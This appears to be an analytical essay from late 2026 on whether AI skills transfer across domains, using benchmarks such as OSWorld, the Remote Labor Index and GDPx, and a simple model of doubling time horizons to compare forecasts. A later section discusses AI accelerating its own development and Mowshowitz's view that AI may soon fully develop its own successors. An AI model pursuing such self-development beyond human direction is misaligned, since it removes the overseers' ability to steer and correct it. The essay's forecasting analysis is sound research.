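Computer use offers an early test of Kwa's prediction. METR's estimate relied partly on OSWorld, a set of simple tasks that take people a median of about two minutes. In May 2025 the best system completed just over 40% of them and people completed about 73%, according to Ho. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best agent 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

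Longer tasks were much harder. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by following a guide, finding the amounts in receipts and bank records, and handling an email that arrives while it is working. A task counts as complete only if the result passes every check, and tasks have an average of 27 checks each.

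| Model | Version of the test | Tasks completed | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August 2026, with changes by Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, November 2026 | 55% | 89% |

The second row comes from Steel.dev and the third from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Part of the rise may come from changes to the tasks and grading between versions.

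If every task took 1.6 hours and β were 0.6, these scores would correspond to a time horizon of about 20 minutes in June and two hours in November. The June figure may be too high, since two other leading models completed only 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. The best models had a horizon of roughly two hours in software in March 2025, 20 months before the November scores. METR had estimated that computer use was about two years behind software, so computer use seems to have improved about as fast.

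The gap may not have closed, because performance on software tasks has improved too. METR has warned since May 2026 that its software tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody can calculate the current ratio with any confidence. An equal pace also doesn't prove that skill at software transferred to computer use, because developers also trained models specifically to operate computers.

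The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring economic value. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. It tests agents on real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is strong evidence that recent progress extends beyond exam questions and programming puzzles.

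But the same model improved very unevenly. Except for the Remote Labor Index, the figures below come from Mowshowitz, who compares Fable 5.2 with the best earlier Claude model. The earlier score on the index is from Claude Opus 5.5.

| Test | Earlier model | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | About 21% | 41.3% |
| BenchCAD (computer-aided design, with tools) | 65% | 83% |
| OSWorld 2.1, tasks completed | 53% | 55% |
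| Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| PhysicianBench | 68% | 64% |

Anthropic attributes the drop on PhysicianBench to noise. Even so, if a single general ability had improved enough to double the score on freelance projects, it should have helped more with law.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) also found wide differences between the 11 fields it tested, which include chip design, biology and law. The best model scored 12% overall, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law. The tasks are deliberately very hard, so a model that scores zero in law may still be useful to lawyers, and a model can make real progress without scoring above zero until it completes its first task.

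### A skill that starts 50 times behind

In a simple model, pace matters more than the initial gap. Suppose the leading skill has a horizon of 100 minutes that doubles every four months, while another skill has a horizon of two minutes. The shorter horizon must double about 5.6 times (log₂ 50) to reach 100 minutes.

| Pace of the second skill | Doubling time | Time to reach 100 minutes | Leader's advantage after 23 months |
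|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader | 4 months | 23 months | 50 times |
| Half | 8 months | 45 months | About 350 times |
| A quarter | 16 months | 90 months | About 940 times |
| Tesla's measured pace | 20 months | 113 months | About 1,140 times |

If both skills improve at the same pace, the second reaches the leader's present level in under two years but never catches up, because the leader keeps improving. To catch up, it would have to improve faster. If it doubled every two months, for example, it would take 23 months.

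Transfer can enter the model as a share, τ, of the leader's gains that carries over to the second skill:

pace of the second skill = τ × pace of the leader + *d*,

where *d* is the number of doublings a year that come from training on the second skill itself. The leader makes three doublings a year. If a quarter of its gains carry over and developers do nothing else, the second skill makes 0.75 doublings a year, or one every 16 months. If developers add enough direct training for another 2.25 doublings a year, it keeps up with the leader.

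The formula also shows why past progress in computer use is hard to interpret. Full transfer with no direct training (τ = 1, *d* = 0) and no transfer with heavy direct training (τ = 0, *d* = 3) both produce three doublings a year. The results would differ only if developers stopped working on computer use. The skill would then keep improving in the first case and stall in the second.

### Jobs that need several skills

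Most jobs require several skills, and AI is improving at them at different rates. Suppose a ten-hour job consists of six hours of programming, three hours of work in office software and one hour of negotiating with a client. AI can already do the programming and will be able to do the office work in 23 months. It will need 90 months before it can negotiate, so nobody can hand the whole job to AI until then.

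The job changes long before then, though. If the AI's time costs almost nothing, a person needs only four hours for each job now and one hour after 23 months, so output per person rises to 2.5 times and then ten times its original level. Forecasts of full automation therefore depend on the slowest skill, but forecasts of large economic effects may not. METR similarly expects the automation of AI research to depend on progress in the last skills to be automated.

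According to METR's January note, doubling an AI's time horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can delegate to it, because an AI that fails half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix.

Results from OSWorld 2.0 suggest that missing skills matter more than random slips. If Fable 5.2 had an independent 89% chance of passing each of 27 checks, it would complete only about 4% of tasks. It completed 55%, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. In June, XLANG Lab found that agents handled individual clicks and code well but lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived midway and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from or repairing mistakes.

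Ho adds two requirements that a time horizon leaves out, one of which is reliability. The best model of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success, but only about 15 minutes at 80%. Extending the curve to 99% gives less than a minute, although METR considers its data too sparse for such an estimate. A driving system needs much higher reliability than 99%, so a horizon measured at 50% is a poor guide to when such a system will be ready.

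The other requirement is context. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and a language model can write a good one in seconds. But Ho's correspondence was hard to automate because a reply might depend on an earlier in-person conversation or on which projects he wanted to take on. Better reasoning would not supply that information. Someone would have to record the conversations and give the model access to them, which raises privacy and security problems.

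### Does skill at mathematics and code spread by itself?

The economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog Overcoming Bias in November 2026 that even an explosive improvement in AI's mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the economy. He compares AI to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics. Those people might learn other jobs well, but the country would not get rich, because the world buys little mathematical advice and mathematical skill raises productivity too little in other professions.

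Hanson's argument depends on what makes some people smarter than others. He bets that it is mostly better brain hardware, which applies a large stock of particular skills, inherited from human culture, more quickly and reliably. If he is right, an AI that becomes superb at mathematics still has to acquire most other skills one by one. In the formula, τ is then small and most jobs need their own *d*. If the difference is instead a few general methods for learning, an AI could acquire those methods and apply them to any job.

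He also cites economic evidence. He says that AI has gained little traction in most other jobs, that AI companies' revenue from customers has levelled off far below what their spending requires, and that total pay for programmers has not noticeably risen, though he thinks it would have if AI had made them much more productive. That expectation holds only if customers buy much more software when it gets cheaper. If programmers became twice as productive and customers wanted only 50% more software, total pay could fall.

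Readers of the blog objected that organisations are slow to use what AI can already do. One pointed out that many software engineers had found it obvious for only about a year that AI agents should have large effects, so companies had not yet been through a full cycle of reviews and hiring plans. Another said that if someone used AI to make shared code run three times faster, colleagues might still reject the changes because they would have to understand and trust them. These objections weaken Hanson's evidence about transfer but support his forecast, since slow adoption would delay the economic effects even if AI could do every job. Hanson doesn't want policy to rest on his estimate, and favours requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance of around $100 billion per event.

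Burnham also thinks transfer may be weak, but he is less pessimistic about how quickly AI could improve across many fields. In his "contingent" world, where developers have to improve each ability separately, broad gains continue as long as developers pay for them. The forecast then depends on which fields developers spend money on. Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can make very profitable use of the best models. If so, developers would have little reason to train models for other fields, which would fall further behind.

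The results of *GDPx* are compatible with this. Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and trading, GPT-6 Astra led in AI research and materials science, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in software engineering and biology. This pattern would arise if the three companies invested in different areas, although the biology result is probably due to safety filters that blocked some of the answers.

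In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect transfer to become much stronger. Before GPT-3, developers had to fine-tune a language model for each task. GPT-3 had learned from such a wide range of text that it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples. Barnett and colleagues believe reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, with models that practise a few kinds of task and do poorly at others. They believe training on thousands of varied environments would make models' skills general.

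They estimate how much training this would take. DeepSeek-R1 learned from about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. Raising the computing power for reinforcement learning a thousandfold, to match what developers use for pre-training, would require roughly 6,000 to 10,000 years' worth of tasks. To supply these tasks, they propose having models recreate existing software from a detailed specification, because a program can check whether the copy behaves exactly like the original.

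Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments, so it has a commercial interest in the prediction. But they doubt that recreating software would teach a model high-level management or planning outside software, and they don't claim it would automate all work. Their view is closer to Hanson's than their title suggests.

Burnham's view and that of Barnett and colleagues both imply heavy spending on training environments, but they differ on how the cost grows. If an AI needs 1,000 skills and each costs $10 million to train separately, the total is $10 billion. If the first 200 skills make the other 800 ten times cheaper to learn, the total is $2.8 billion. Researchers could test which view is closer to the truth by leaving one field out of training and checking whether performance in it improves as they train on more of the others.

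Some evidence from robotics suggests that varied training helps. Ai and colleagues found that their robots did worse at new tasks without the most varied data. Fable 5.2 also beat most specialised robot models on the simulated tasks of RoboDojo, and Anthropic says the model became much better at controlling robots even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. But Opus 5's large gain on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 hardly carried over to a private set of similar puzzles described by The Decoder. Outsiders can't settle the question from released models, because developers don't publish what they train those models on.

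### AI that builds training for other tasks

Skill could also spread without transferring inside a network. A model that is good at AI research could build the training for other tasks, which would raise *d* in the formula even if τ stayed at zero. To build a model that is better at law, for example, it would have to find out what current models get wrong, write realistic cases, find a reliable way to score answers, train the new model and check that lawyers judged it to be better.

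AI is already strong at some of these steps. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, and this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. That goes well beyond writing code that runs correctly. However, the researchers chose the tasks, all of which were in AI research, so the result doesn't show that a model could decide what good legal advice is.

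Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development as a whole is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed its latest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements could be true if AI is doing more of the work that keeps progress steady, but Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to support the second.

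After an 11-week investigation with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR reported in November that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

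In informal polls, staff at Anthropic estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but even if the estimates were right, a gain of only about twofold for the company would not be surprising. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would be about 1.8 times as fast. As in the ten-hour job, the slowest parts of research limit the overall gain. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that METR had found AI still unable to make the most important contributions to training on its own.

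In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz takes the report as a sign that AI may be less than a year from fully developing its own successors. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but was not confident about this. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version.

The most important caveat for broad gains is that the 1.9-fold figure comes from an index of easily checked tasks. METR says the index may therefore exaggerate the real improvement. The finding supports the first half of the indirect route, in which AI speeds up AI research, but provides little evidence about the second half, in which faster research produces skill at everything else. In the worked model, doubling the pace of research would cut the slow skill's 90 months to 45 if the benefit reached that skill. If only checkable tasks benefited, the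 slow skill would still need 90 months and the leading skill's advantage would grow even faster.

Practice is also hardest to arrange for the second half, because a model can't speed up a real negotiation or a five-year strategy. A model might need less practice if it learned more from each case, and AI could help to solve that research problem.

### What the forecasts assume

Forecasts that sound contradictory often rest on different assumptions about transfer, or concern different milestones.

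| Forecast | What it assumes about transfer | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| METR: month-long software tasks by about 2030 | Nothing outside software and research | Slower growth on longer software tasks |
| Kwa: realistic tasks stay harder by a constant factor | Strong transfer, or equal direct training everywhere | A widening gap on realistic tasks |
| Hanson: decades for AI to spread through the economy | Skill at mathematics and code does little to speed up learning other jobs | Fast learning of jobs that developers did not train for |
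| Burnham: broad gains while developers pay for them | Weak transfer, with separate training for each skill | Continued gains in fields where spending has stopped |
| Barnett and colleagues: general skill from thousands of environments | Transfer grows with the variety of training | No improvement in fields left out of training |
| Mowshowitz: AI may soon develop its own successors | Skill at checkable research tasks extends to the whole research process | Faster experiments without better choices of what to study |

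If AI levels off in research judgement while becoming superb at running experiments, as Ord thinks it could, the last of these forecasts would fail, and so would the indirect route.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a milestone that depends on the skill AI is slowest to acquire. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the jump on the Remote Labor Index and METR's report on Anthropic, so its members might give earlier dates today.

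These dates are compatible with fast progress in most fields. Because the milestone covers every occupation, a single difficult one can delay it, so someone could expect AI to surpass nearly all professionals by the early 2030s and still answer 2050. The medians don't show which occupations the panel expected to come last.

METR measured rates of progress that differ enough to produce the whole range of dates. If a skill had a two-minute horizon in March 2025, that horizon would have to double about 12.3 times to reach 167 hours, or one month of full-time work. It would get there in 2029 if it doubled every four months, and in 2045 if it grew at the pace of Tesla's driving software.
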